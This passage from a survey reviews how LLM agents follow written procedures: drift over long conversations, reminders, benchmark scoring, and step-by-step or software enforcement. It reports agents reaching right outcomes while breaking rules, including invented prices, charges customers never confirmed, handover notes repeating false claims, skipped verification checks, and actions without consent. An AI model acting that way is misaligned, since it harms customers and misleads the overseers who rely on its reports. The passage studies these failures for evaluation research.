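Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, using GPT-4.1 as a reference for behaviour that stays consistent with the goal. At each turn they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

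D = Σ_y q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model assigns to a possible next token y, and p(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 assigns to it. D is zero if the two models' predictions are identical.

In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit. The user kept pushing for a more conversational style. In the other task, models played customers with fixed goals in the airline and retail settings of τ-bench. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the τ-bench task, restating the customer's goal on turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's alignment score from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In one rewriting example, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the word limit on turns 2 and 3, then met it again after a reminder on turn 4.

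To estimate the stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

The equilibrium is the value of D at which the expected change is zero, D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, so the equilibrium was 20.4. Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium to 17.6 for this model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, which is inconsistent with the paper's description of a consistent downward shift.

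Random noise around a fixed average is enough to produce a negative b, which they interpret as a force that pulls the model back towards the equilibrium. If each turn's divergence is an average μ plus independent noise, the expected change is μ − D(t), so b is exactly −1. Both values for Llama 3.1 70B are close to this, at −1.05 and −1.01. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which implies that each deviation from the equilibrium will be followed by one in the opposite direction that is 1.44 times as large, so divergence would never settle. An eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes to fit, so these estimates are probably very imprecise.

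### Whether the two findings conflict

*SEQUOR* measures the share of replies that follow the rules, while *Drift No More?* mainly measures similarity to another model, GPT-4.1. A model can break more rules without moving further from GPT-4.1, and it can move further away without breaking any. It can also be at a stable equilibrium while breaking its instructions on every turn.

The conversations differ in length as well, and a slow decline is hard to see in eight turns. Suppose that compliance eventually falls by 30 points and that each turn covers 5% of the remaining distance. The loss by turn t is then

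30 × (1 − 0.95^(t−1))

This is a decline of 9 points by turn 8 and 28 points by turn 50. Noise could easily hide the decline in an 8-turn experiment, while a 50-turn experiment would show a large drop. Compliance would still be approaching an equilibrium.

The results therefore don't contradict each other, but the evidence for an equilibrium gives little reason to expect models to keep complying in long conversations. Other studies have found both patterns. When Kruthof scored two models turn by turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's adherence under pressure fell mostly on turn 2 and then levelled off, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. In the persona experiment below, the decline continued through turn 28.

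### When and how to remind a model

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, and after every four messages, judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

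Some reminders repeated the whole persona description, and others were a fixed two-sentence instruction to remember it. They came either at three fixed points or whenever the rating had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. In a fifth condition, a monitor model looked at which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a short, specific correction. The model saw each reminder only while writing its next reply. Ratings started at 26 to 28 on average:

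| Reminder | Timing | Final rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Triggered | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | Triggered | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | Triggered | 18.9 | 87% |

The reductions cover only the period after the second rating, when reminders could begin to have an effect, so even the best condition lost almost 8 points overall. Triggered reminders had no clear advantage over scheduled ones, and the first two types typically sent four or five reminders when triggered, instead of three. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder.

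The result for specific corrections is harder to interpret. The monitor received the ratings for individual symptoms, and its corrections were meant to restore the original values. The experiment measured success with the same ratings, so the corrections might have improved the score more than they improved the portrayal.

Reminders don't help every model. Kruthof had models go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4. The share of proposals that departed from the brief fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B, going from 93.4% to 92.1%.

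### Forgetting the rule or losing the state

Most of these studies track a fixed constraint, such as a persona or a word limit, so a failure can't come from losing track of the current state. In the support protocol, an agent that misses the identity check on turn 40 may have lost the rule about second complaints, or it may have lost track of the first complaint. The loss of rule details during long office tasks is an example of losing the rule.

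A few studies come closer to testing the latter. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) found that models rarely contradicted themselves but increasingly forgot earlier commitments as conversations got longer. Chen and colleagues also added up to four blocks of neutral clarification after a user had accepted or rejected a change, to see whether the confusion persisted. But the user announces each decision, so the model never has to work out the new state from a written transition rule.

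A direct test could use the support protocol in pairs of conversations, one starting with a complaint and the other with a calm message. Both continue with the same neutral filler, whose length varies from pair to pair. The correct state at the end is 0b in the conversation that started with a complaint and 0a in the other, so one more complaint requires an identity check only in the former. The filler has to come during normal service, because two calm turns would end the caution state.

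The evaluator would then make three copies of each conversation. In one, they ask what the protocol requires after a second complaint. In another, they ask how many complaints are on the count. In the third, they send a complaint without asking anything and see whether the agent checks identity. Separate copies prevent one answer from helping with the next. For conversations that start with a complaint, the results would suggest different causes:

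| Answer about the rule | Answer about the state | Identity check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Made | The agent is following the protocol |
| Wrong | Right | Missed | It has lost the rule |
| Right | Wrong | Missed | It has lost the state |
| Right | Right | Missed | It can retrieve both but does not apply them |

An agent could get one conversation right by guessing the count or by checking identity after every complaint, so the evaluator should mark a pair correct only if the agent gets both conversations right. If answers about the rule stay accurate as the filler gets longer but answers about the count get worse, the agent is losing track of the state.

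A question can also prompt a model to search the conversation for something it would otherwise have overlooked. The evaluator could therefore add two more copies with a reminder just before the final complaint. One reminder would state only the rule, and the other only the current count. If only the count restores the identity check, the agent had probably lost track of the state, and if only the rule does, it had probably stopped applying the rule. A reminder with both, like a specific correction from a monitor, might work better than either alone but would not show which one the agent had needed.

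## Right results reached by breaking the procedure

A support agent that skips the identity check on turn 40 may still solve the customer's problem, and a benchmark that scores only the outcome would count the conversation as a success. Cao and colleagues call this a corrupt success. Estimates of how often it happens vary widely, mostly because evaluators count different things as violations. People also disagree about whether a violation matters when the result is right.

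### How τ-bench scores a conversation

Much of the evidence comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions such as to return a water bottle and ask how much money that would save. The instructions are specific enough that the policy allows only one correct final database. The score is

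r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the refund amount. Each is 0 otherwise.

The retail policy also requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, even if the customer has already given a user ID. Before making any change, the agent must list its details and get an explicit "yes". Neither step alters the database, so an agent could skip both and still score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may not be enough for real success, and give the example of a return made without the customer's confirmation.

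When the policy was removed from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there did not depend on having read the procedure. On the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench*, can also check whether statements about the conversation are true and whether the agent made the expected tool calls. But each task uses only some of these checks, and the telecom tasks check only conditions on the final state.

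### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao and colleagues propose a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It divides an agent's actions into reads, which retrieve information, writes, which change a record, and communication with the customer. A comparison of databases covers only the net effect of the writes. The method adds four integrity checks, each of which compares two parts of the record:

| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
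|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The rules and the agent's actions | The agent sends a refund to a gift card without asking, after the customer chose another method |
| Policy faithfulness | The rules and what the agent says they are | The agent promises free cancellation for 48 hours, but the policy allows 24 |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it does and its tool calls | The agent announces a transfer but never calls the transfer tool |
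| Data faithfulness | The tool results and what the agent reports | The agent says that an 11 pm flight leaves at 5 pm |

Two more checks cover the quality of the interaction: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, and whether it answered direct questions. GPT-5 acts as the judge and gives each check a 1 or a 0. The gated score is then

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

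U is τ-bench's own score. The next four terms are the integrity checks, in the table's order, and the last two are the interaction checks. If any term is zero, the whole product is zero.

In one airline case, a customer asked Mistral-Large-3 for an upgrade from basic economy to economy. Without looking up the fare, the agent estimated a new price of $200 and quoted a difference of $69, which the customer agreed to pay. The agent then made the upgrade, and the system charged $209. The final database was the expected one, so U = 1. But the agent had invented a price (I_df = 0), exceeded the amount the customer accepted (I_intent = 0) and made a charge the customer had not confirmed (I_pc = 0). The gated score is therefore

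1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0

Cao and colleagues also say the agent understated the original price as $131, because the customer had paid $161. This criticism is doubtful, because the new fare was $340 and a charge of $209 implies that the system also started from $131. The other $30 matches the price of travel insurance for one passenger. The invented $200 is still enough to fail the data check, and the customer paid three times the agreed amount.

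### Results for three models

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. In the table, pass^4 is the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded:

| Model and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 | Successes counted as corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 27% |
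| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 56% |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 38% |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 76% |
| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 78% |

In retail, Mistral has a higher ordinary score than Kimi but a lower gated score, so a company that chose between them by outcome alone would pick Mistral, which broke more rules.

The gate lowers pass^4 more sharply because all four attempts must be free of violations. If GPT-5's violations in retail had been spread evenly over its successes, its gated pass^4 would have been about 0.17 (0.58 × 0.73⁴). The actual 0.24 suggests that the violations were somewhat concentrated in particular tasks.

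Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline runs that the judge had classed as corrupt successes. The models went wrong in different ways:

| Type of violation | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 35% | 30% | 24% |
| Policy faithfulness | 30% | 48% | 26% |
| Execution consistency | 19% | 2% | 15% |
| Data faithfulness | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| Customer's wishes or questions | 11% | 2% | 6% |

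GPT-5 most often did something the policy didn't allow, such as offering unauthorised compensation or transferring a customer unnecessarily. Kimi mainly misstated the rules. Mistral invented prices and flight details and made arithmetic errors, often in neatly formatted summaries that looked reliable.

GPT-5 rarely misreported data, but in one case it repeated a customer's false claim about her membership. The customer, a regular member, complained about a delay and said she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as regular, but still called her a "Gold member" in its handover note to a human colleague. The run scored 1 because the database was unchanged, but a colleague who trusted the note could have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

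### How well the headline rate holds up

The rates of 27% to 78% also count runs where the model ignored a customer's wishes or failed to answer a question, which doesn't necessarily break a procedure. Removing the checks for these two failures would change little in the airline runs. They were involved in at most 4 of GPT-5's 32 corrupt successes, so its rate would fall from 27% to about 23% at the lowest. There is no similar breakdown for retail.

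The two faithfulness checks make a bigger difference. τ-bench's policy prohibits making up information, so a false statement breaks a rule, but it is a different problem from a skipped or forbidden action. Only 50 of the 131 airline cases included a policy compliance failure. Counting only those, about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes were corrupt, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's.

The gate also gives all violations equal weight, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong statement about a baggage allowance affects the score as much as an unauthorised charge.

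GPT-5 judged its own runs and its competitors', which creates a risk of bias. The manual review confirmed 124 of the 131 flagged cases, with similar precision for all three models, so GPT-5 did not wrongly flag many more of the other two models' runs than its own. But the review did not cover the roughly 165 airline successes that GPT-5 had passed, so it can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed or whether it missed more in its own runs. If it missed more in its own runs, its true violation rate is higher than reported and its lead is smaller.

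### Faults in the benchmark

The benchmark partly caused some corrupt successes. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel or change. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message contained the marker that ends a conversation, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking. The database stayed unchanged and the run scored 1.

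If the conversation had lasted one more turn, GPT-5 would have made the booking and scored 0, although the policy allows new bookings. Cao and colleagues identify three flaws here:

- The task's definition leaves out a legitimate way to help the customer.
- The written criteria forbid only cancelling or changing the old ticket, which contradicts the database check's ban on any change.
- The simulated customer ended the conversation too early.

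This also means that a score of 1 isn't always necessary for a good result.

The early endings also affect the comparison between models. Cao and colleagues attribute GPT-5's missing booking and four of Mistral's 14 failures of execution consistency to the simulator. But in two Mistral runs that they treat as signs of a systematic failure to act, the customer also confirmed and ended the conversation in one message. The counts of execution failures are therefore probably too high, although both runs were still corrupt because Mistral invented a flight in one and misquoted a group fare in the other.

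*τ²-Bench* reports that simulated customers made mistakes in 40% of conversations in τ-bench's retail domain, and critical mistakes in 12%.

### Other ways of counting

Other studies confirm that corrupt successes happen, but how often depends on how they are defined. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to extract the checkable rules from the prompt and to look for violations. It found at least one violation in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score. Many violations were trivial. Across all of the model's runs, 449 of the 723 recorded violations were cases where it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the policy prohibits.

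*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) used a much narrower definition. It looked for runs in which an agent changed a record without first retrieving the information that a rule depended on, but still produced the right database. The code that detected these runs agreed perfectly with one author's labels on about 400 runs. Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was still available for booking.

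The best evidence for newer models comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026). It uses 47 simulated worlds built from real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care, for example by arranging for a new walker. Code checked whether the agent had the necessary permission and evidence for each action, and whether the action was prohibited. The 14 models achieved all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, and broke a rule in 254 of those 921.

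| Study | What counts as a violation | Checker | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Any rule extracted from the prompt | Judge model | 83% of successes |
| Cao and colleagues | Any of six checks | Judge model | 27–78% of successes |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Missing permission or evidence, or a prohibited action | Code | 28% of successes |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | A missing lookup before a change | Code | 8–17% of runs with a change |

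The last rate is a share of all runs with a change, including failed ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The models and tasks also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the definition.

In *BABA-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of runs, but did so while following the rules in only 52.5%. Grok 4.6 also did both in 52.5% of runs, although it achieved the outcomes in only 66.0%. Kimi K3 did better than GPT-5.6 Terra on outcomes alone (61.7% against 53.9%) but worse when the rules also counted (36.9% against 46.1%). These rankings are uncertain because the benchmark has only 47 worlds. The grade leaves out 134 rules of conduct that require judgement, so the real share of runs with a violation may be higher.

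### Whether a skipped step matters if the result is right

Some required steps are redundant, such as the support protocol's second identity check when it comes only ten minutes after the first. Sharma and colleagues describe an agent that correctly added $248 and $259 in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. They note that such a shortcut can seem desirable because it saves time and tokens.

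Procedures can also be badly written, and enforcing them too literally can make results worse. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks an agent's actions against the policy before they take effect. In one task, the model blocked a valid action because the agent had not formally offered insurance again to a customer who had already declined it. The agent succeeded in all four attempts without this check and in two of four with it.

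Even experts may disagree about whether an agent broke a rule. In a run described in *Soteria* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class so that it could cancel it, and received full credit on τ²-bench. *Soteria* classifies the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. But τ-bench's original policy allows cabin changes on any reservation and cancellation of any business reservation that hasn't been flown yet. The final database also matched the expected one, so the benchmark's solution probably included the upgrade. A stronger complaint is that the agent should have checked whether the customer had already used any of the flights.

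These examples are good reasons to remove or rewrite particular rules, but weaker reasons to let an agent skip steps whenever it expects the right result, because it is sometimes wrong. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic where Gold members pay less. When a customer books an appointment and mentions being a Gold member, almost all agents calculate the price without looking up the membership, which is harmless if the customer is honest.

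Suppose that the check would find a problem with probability p, that an undetected problem costs L, and that the check costs c. The check is worth making if

p × L > c

If one in 50 customers falsely claims to be a Gold member and each false claim costs the clinic $40, skipping the membership check costs an average of 80 cents per customer, far more than a database lookup. Yet an agent that never checks gets the right result for 49 of 50 customers, and for all of them in a benchmark where every customer is honest. False claims would probably also become more common once people learned that nobody checks them.

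An auditor may also ask for a record that the clinic followed its procedure, and a right result doesn't provide one. Looking up the membership afterwards may show that the customer was entitled to the discount, but not that the clinic followed the steps.

Failing to get permission is different from failing to check a fact, because showing that the person would have agreed doesn't excuse it. In *BABA-Bench*, 164 of the 254 corrupt successes lacked a necessary permission, and across all runs most permission failures concerned the patient's consent. If an agent shares medical records without consent, the patient may still get the walker, but the disclosure is itself a harm that the outcome score leaves out. The same applies to changes that a customer has not confirmed. These were common on τ²-bench, where *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for blocking forbidden tool calls, counted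 338 such changes.

An evaluator can often test whether a skipped factual check matters by changing the fact it verifies. In the clinic example, they would rerun the conversation with a customer who falsely claims to be a Gold member. If the agent gives the discount, the check was necessary. If no realistic change makes the result wrong, the step may be redundant, and its owner can decide whether to keep it for record-keeping.

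### What to do with each kind of run

An evaluator can record compliance and the result separately, which gives four kinds of run:

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the procedure** | Accept the run. | Look for a fault in the procedure, the tools or the test, as well as in the agent's judgement. |
| **Broke the procedure** | Find the rule. If it is necessary, fail the run. If not, change the rule. | Fail the run, and check whether the violation caused the wrong result. |

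A single score can't distinguish these cases. An outcome score counts every run with a right result as a success, even if the run broke the procedure. A gated score counts those corrupt successes as failures, which groups them with ordinary failures even though the two need different fixes.

The distinction also matters when developers train a model on its own successful runs, since corrupt successes could teach it to break rules. Yu (2026) tested this in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, using Qwen3-8B on tasks in which an attacker had planted malicious instructions. Before training, the model broke a rule in 37.2% of runs. Training on all its successful runs lowered this to 30.8%, and leaving out the corrupt ones lowered it only to 28.8%. When Yu also used runs with forbidden actions as examples of what to avoid, the rate fell to 10.3%. It may therefore be better to train on corrupt successes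 as labelled mistakes than to discard them.

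## Supplying the procedure step by step or enforcing it in software

A company whose agent keeps breaking a procedure can rewrite the prompt, or it can move part of the procedure into software. The options below run from the most control for the model to the least. They differ in who keeps the state and who decides that it has changed:

| Option | Who stores the state | Who decides the transition |
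|---|---|---|
| Whole procedure in the prompt | Nobody, so the model reconstructs it from the conversation | The model |
| State label in every reply | The model, in the text of the conversation | The model |
| One step released at a time | A server | The server, once the model reports that the step is done |
| Software selects the state | Software | Software, usually after a model has interpreted the message |
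| Software checks tool calls | The company's database and the log of calls | The model, but software can refuse a call |

Zhang and colleagues compared several levels of control with the same model and tasks. In each 44-turn episode, a user asks for the steps of a project out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps again without wanting them repeated. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes no mistake on any turn. These are the success rates for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects:

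| What the agent gets | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction on each turn, derived from the state | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, and software that refuses disallowed steps | 98% | 95% |

Thinking helped most when the software handled the least of the procedure. Part of this model's gain from enforcing the state, rather than only instructing the model, comes from the scoring, which counts a step as carried out if the agent quotes the step's code while declining to do it. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting such quotations as steps carried out, the gain was no longer significant.

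### The model writes down its state

An agent that did no thinking but had to keep its own list of finished steps succeeded in 70% of these episodes, even though its list could contain mistakes. An agent that only read an accurate checklist succeeded in 55%.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Procedural Rules* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a shorter written record, a single label for the state, in a video game where a model plays a merchant. When a player says "Great, let's do it!", the merchant should review the order if it has just named a price, but make the sale if it has already reviewed the order. The prompt therefore tells the model to identify the previous state first and report it in a field of its reply.

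Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, played the merchant in 300 dialogues for each of two scenarios, and another model played the customer. The score is the share of completed sales that went through the final review:

| Prompt contains | Customer wants specific items | Customer wants recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the states | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| Descriptions and transition conditions | 97.7% | 92.0% |
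| The same, and an instruction to identify the previous state | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| Descriptions, conditions and a field for the previous state | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| All four | 100% | 99.6% |

Kim and colleagues report an improvement from 78.1% to 99.6%, but about two-thirds of the gain comes from adding the transition conditions, which any careful prompt would include. Adding the instruction and the field together then cut sales without a review from 22 to 1 out of 274. The instruction alone made the results worse, perhaps because a model with thinking off can work out the answer only by writing it in the reply. A general instruction to think step by step, added to the descriptions and conditions, gave 98.2% and 89.4%, so what the model wrote down mattered.

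The score depends on labels that the model gave its own replies, so a merchant that labelled a reply "final check" without listing the order would pass. The score also covers only one transition. Because the model writes the labels, a wrong one may mislead later turns, as wrong totals did in the running-sum experiments.

In the same prompt, the merchant writes a placeholder instead of the total price, and software fills in the total from the merchant's list of items. The share of offers whose total matched the list rose from 81.4% to 100%. This is expected when software does the sum, but it shows how software can use a state label to determine when to intervene.

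### Releasing one step at a time

A model that labels its state still has the whole procedure in its prompt and can jump ahead. Schabert and Peters, in *One Step at a Time*, tested a server that prevents this. The model calls a tool to get an instruction, carries it out, submits a short record of what it did, and receives the next instruction. The server stores the model's position in the procedure but relies on the model to report that a step is finished. For comparison, Schabert and Peters also ran the same models with the same procedure text in their system prompts.

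The experiment had 15,475 trials with four open-weight models in 13 domains of Amazon's SOP-Bench. Schabert and Peters measured adherence from the log of tool calls. Coverage is the share of the expected tools that the model called, and a trial is adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. Grounded success is the share of all trials that are adherent and have the right answer. Path consistency is the share of a domain's adherent trials that follow its most common sequence of tool calls, averaged across domains.

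The threshold of one half allows for procedures that legitimately end early, but an agent that skips half of the required tools also passes. Coverage doesn't depend on the order of the tool calls, their arguments or their results, so a support agent that filed its ticket after the transfer instead of before it would still have full coverage.

These are the results with the procedure in the prompt and with one step at a time, in the 12 domains where Schabert and Peters considered the threshold usable:

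| Model | Adherence | Path consistency | Grounded success | Change in raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Right answers reached without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% of trials to 0.2–0.3%. This drop accounts for about two-thirds of Ministral's 6.5-point gain in grounded success. The other 2.3 points came from additional right answers and could be due to chance. The three larger models lost raw accuracy, mostly because they lost right answers that had skipped the procedure and did not gain others to replace them. The gains in path consistency were statistically clear only for DeepSeek and GLM.

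The effect varied widely between procedures. Averaged over the four models, grounded success rose by 39.8 points on a procedure for detecting falsified web traffic, where the models had often ignored the procedure in their prompts. It fell by 21.6 points on video classification and 14.0 points on the hard referral-abuse procedure. Both have many branches, and Schabert and Peters suggest that a model does worse on them when it can't look ahead.

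### Right answers without the checks

The most striking result concerns *know_your_business*, a procedure for verifying business customers. With the procedure in the prompt, between 31% and 49% of each model's right answers came from trials that were not adherent:

| Model | Right answers with the prompt (of 90) | Of these, not adherent | Right answers with one step at a time (of 90) | Of these, not adherent |
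|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

Schabert and Peters describe these as answers the models reached without using any of the required verification tools. Their threshold doesn't establish that, because an agent that called a third of the tools would also count as not adherent.

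Step-by-step delivery affected the models differently here. Kimi's adherent right answers rose from 37 to 54, so it found the right answer more often when it made the checks. DeepSeek's went from 37 to 35, and it also lost the 36 right answers it had reached by shortcut. Its total therefore fell by more than half, from 73 to 35, but a bank that must be able to show its checks could have used only 37 of the original 73.

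### Costs and limits of step-by-step delivery

Releasing one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, because the software sent the growing conversation again at every step. Caching the repeated text would reduce this. Ministral was still cheaper than Kimi, the best model, at 1.0 cents per trial against 4.4 cents.

Part of the effect on adherence follows from the design, because a model that must report on each instruction to get the next one has to go through the steps in some form. It could still report completing a step it hadn't done, which may explain Ministral's three remaining cases.

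The result for the larger models also depends on the threshold. If a trial has to use every expected tool, step-by-step delivery lowers adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs, so there is no way to tell which threshold gives the more accurate figure. In two domains, Schabert and Peters took the expected tools to be those used in most correct runs with the prompt, which favours the prompt. Without those domains, DeepSeek's gain in grounded success is 5.0 points instead of 0.4.

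The two conditions differed in more than the timing of the instructions. The server's version included extra directions for each step, such as treating an empty tool result as a success. The authors had also corrected the procedures using records from the step-by-step runs on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation. Each model attempted each task once, with simulated tools.

### When following the procedure gives the wrong answer

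SOP-Bench has a fourteenth domain, warehouse package inspection, which Schabert and Peters excluded because of a faulty tool. The agent is supposed to call a tool that reports whether a package's barcode matches the order. The simulated tool instead reported a match whenever the order number was even, regardless of the barcode. The answer key used separately generated values, which differed from the tool's output in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that relied on the tool could score at most 58.7%.

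DeepSeek scored 45% when given the procedure one step at a time and 57% with the whole procedure in the prompt. In the step-by-step runs, it called the tool and acted on the result, as instructed. In the runs with the full procedure, it skipped the tool and took the barcode result from a column in the task data. Accuracy alone would not show that the higher-scoring runs ignored the procedure.

One customer-service procedure had two tests in the wrong order. Its final steps contained a decision tree for marking a case as resolved or escalating it, and the test for escalation came first, so models matched it before they reached the test for resolved cases. In pilot runs, models scored 14 points lower on this procedure when they received it step by step than when it was in the prompt. The misordered tests were visible in the records for each step, and after an AI agent read the records and reversed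 the order, which took under a minute, the gap shrank to 4 points.

A model that sees the whole procedure may notice that a later rule fits better and apply it. When a server releases one step at a time, the model can't see later rules, so whoever writes the procedure has to get the order right. The repair was quick because the record showed which step had failed. With only a wrong final answer, someone would have had to read through the conversations to find it.

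### When another model chooses the next step

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, argue that software of this kind is now a handicap. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 procedures for travel booking, technical support and insurance claims. In one condition the whole procedure was in the prompt. In the other, the framework LangGraph supplied the instructions for the current step only. A judge model rated 200 conversations per procedure in each condition, and a low rating for completing the procedure counted as a failure:

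| Procedure | Whole procedure in the prompt | Step supplied by LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Travel (14 steps) | 11.5% failed | 24.0% failed |
| Technical support (14 steps) | 0.5% failed | 9.0% failed |
| Insurance (55 steps) | 5.0% failed | 17.0% failed |

The software stored the state here, but Claude chose the next step at every branch. A wrong choice put the agent in the wrong part of the procedure, where it could not see the other parts that might have revealed the mistake. In the insurance conversations, such errors made the agent skip phases or loop.

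The comparison is therefore good evidence against hiding the procedure from a capable model while another model call does the routing. It is much weaker evidence about software that computes the transition from a tool result, because the conversations that Dennis and colleagues tested involved no tools. On JourneyBench, for example, moving the conditions into code raised GPT-4o's score when a tool failed. The judge used by Dennis and colleagues also rated quality without checking a trace, so it could have missed a skipped check. A second judge, GPT-4.1, agreed that the prompt gave better results on completion, accuracy and consistency.

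### Showing only the current part of a compiled procedure

Yu and colleagues, who rewrote SOPBench's bank procedure, also built software that shows the model only the part of the procedure it is working on. They call this paging. A main procedure calls smaller ones, such as "check that this user exists", and the software records where to return when each one finishes. The visible part averages about 570 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the official text.

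The model still does the interpreting. It uses a special tool to enter a subprocedure, report the result with evidence, or choose a branch. The software records departures from the procedure but doesn't block them. These are the shares of the 125 bank tasks that each model passed with the whole rewritten procedure and with paging:

| Model | Whole rewritten procedure | Paging |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.4% | 92.8% |
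| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.2% | 48.8% |

With paging, DeepSeek refused correctly in all 86 tasks that required a refusal. The two strongest models' gains were consistent across seven domains, as were Qwen2.5-7B's losses in the six where Yu and colleagues tested it.

To test whether paging helped by hiding the rest of the procedure, they kept the whole text in view and put the current part first. DeepSeek passed 88.2% of 819 tasks with the ordinary text, 91.0% with the current part first, and 92.9% with paging, so putting the current part first produced more than half of the gain. Paging had lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score, and restoring the whole text did not reverse the drop, so the cause is probably working through the procedure part by part. GPT-4o-mini often kept making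 checks after it had finished the task, but even if every run whose only fault was the sequence of calls is counted as a pass, it scores 64.0%, well below its score without paging.

This seems to contradict the gain for Ministral, the small model in *One Step at a Time*. But Ministral only had to request the next instruction, whereas paging requires a model to enter and leave subprocedures and output each verdict in the right form. Ministral is also newer than the two models that did badly. Neither study isolates the effects of these differences, so a developer with a small model should test it with either method before adopting that method.

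With paging, DeepSeek needed more calls per task, and the average number of prompt tokens rose from about 86,000 to 169,000. The compiler started from conditions that SOPBench provides in machine-readable form. A company with an ordinary manual would first have to produce such conditions from it, and the study doesn't test that step.

### A state machine between the operator and a robot

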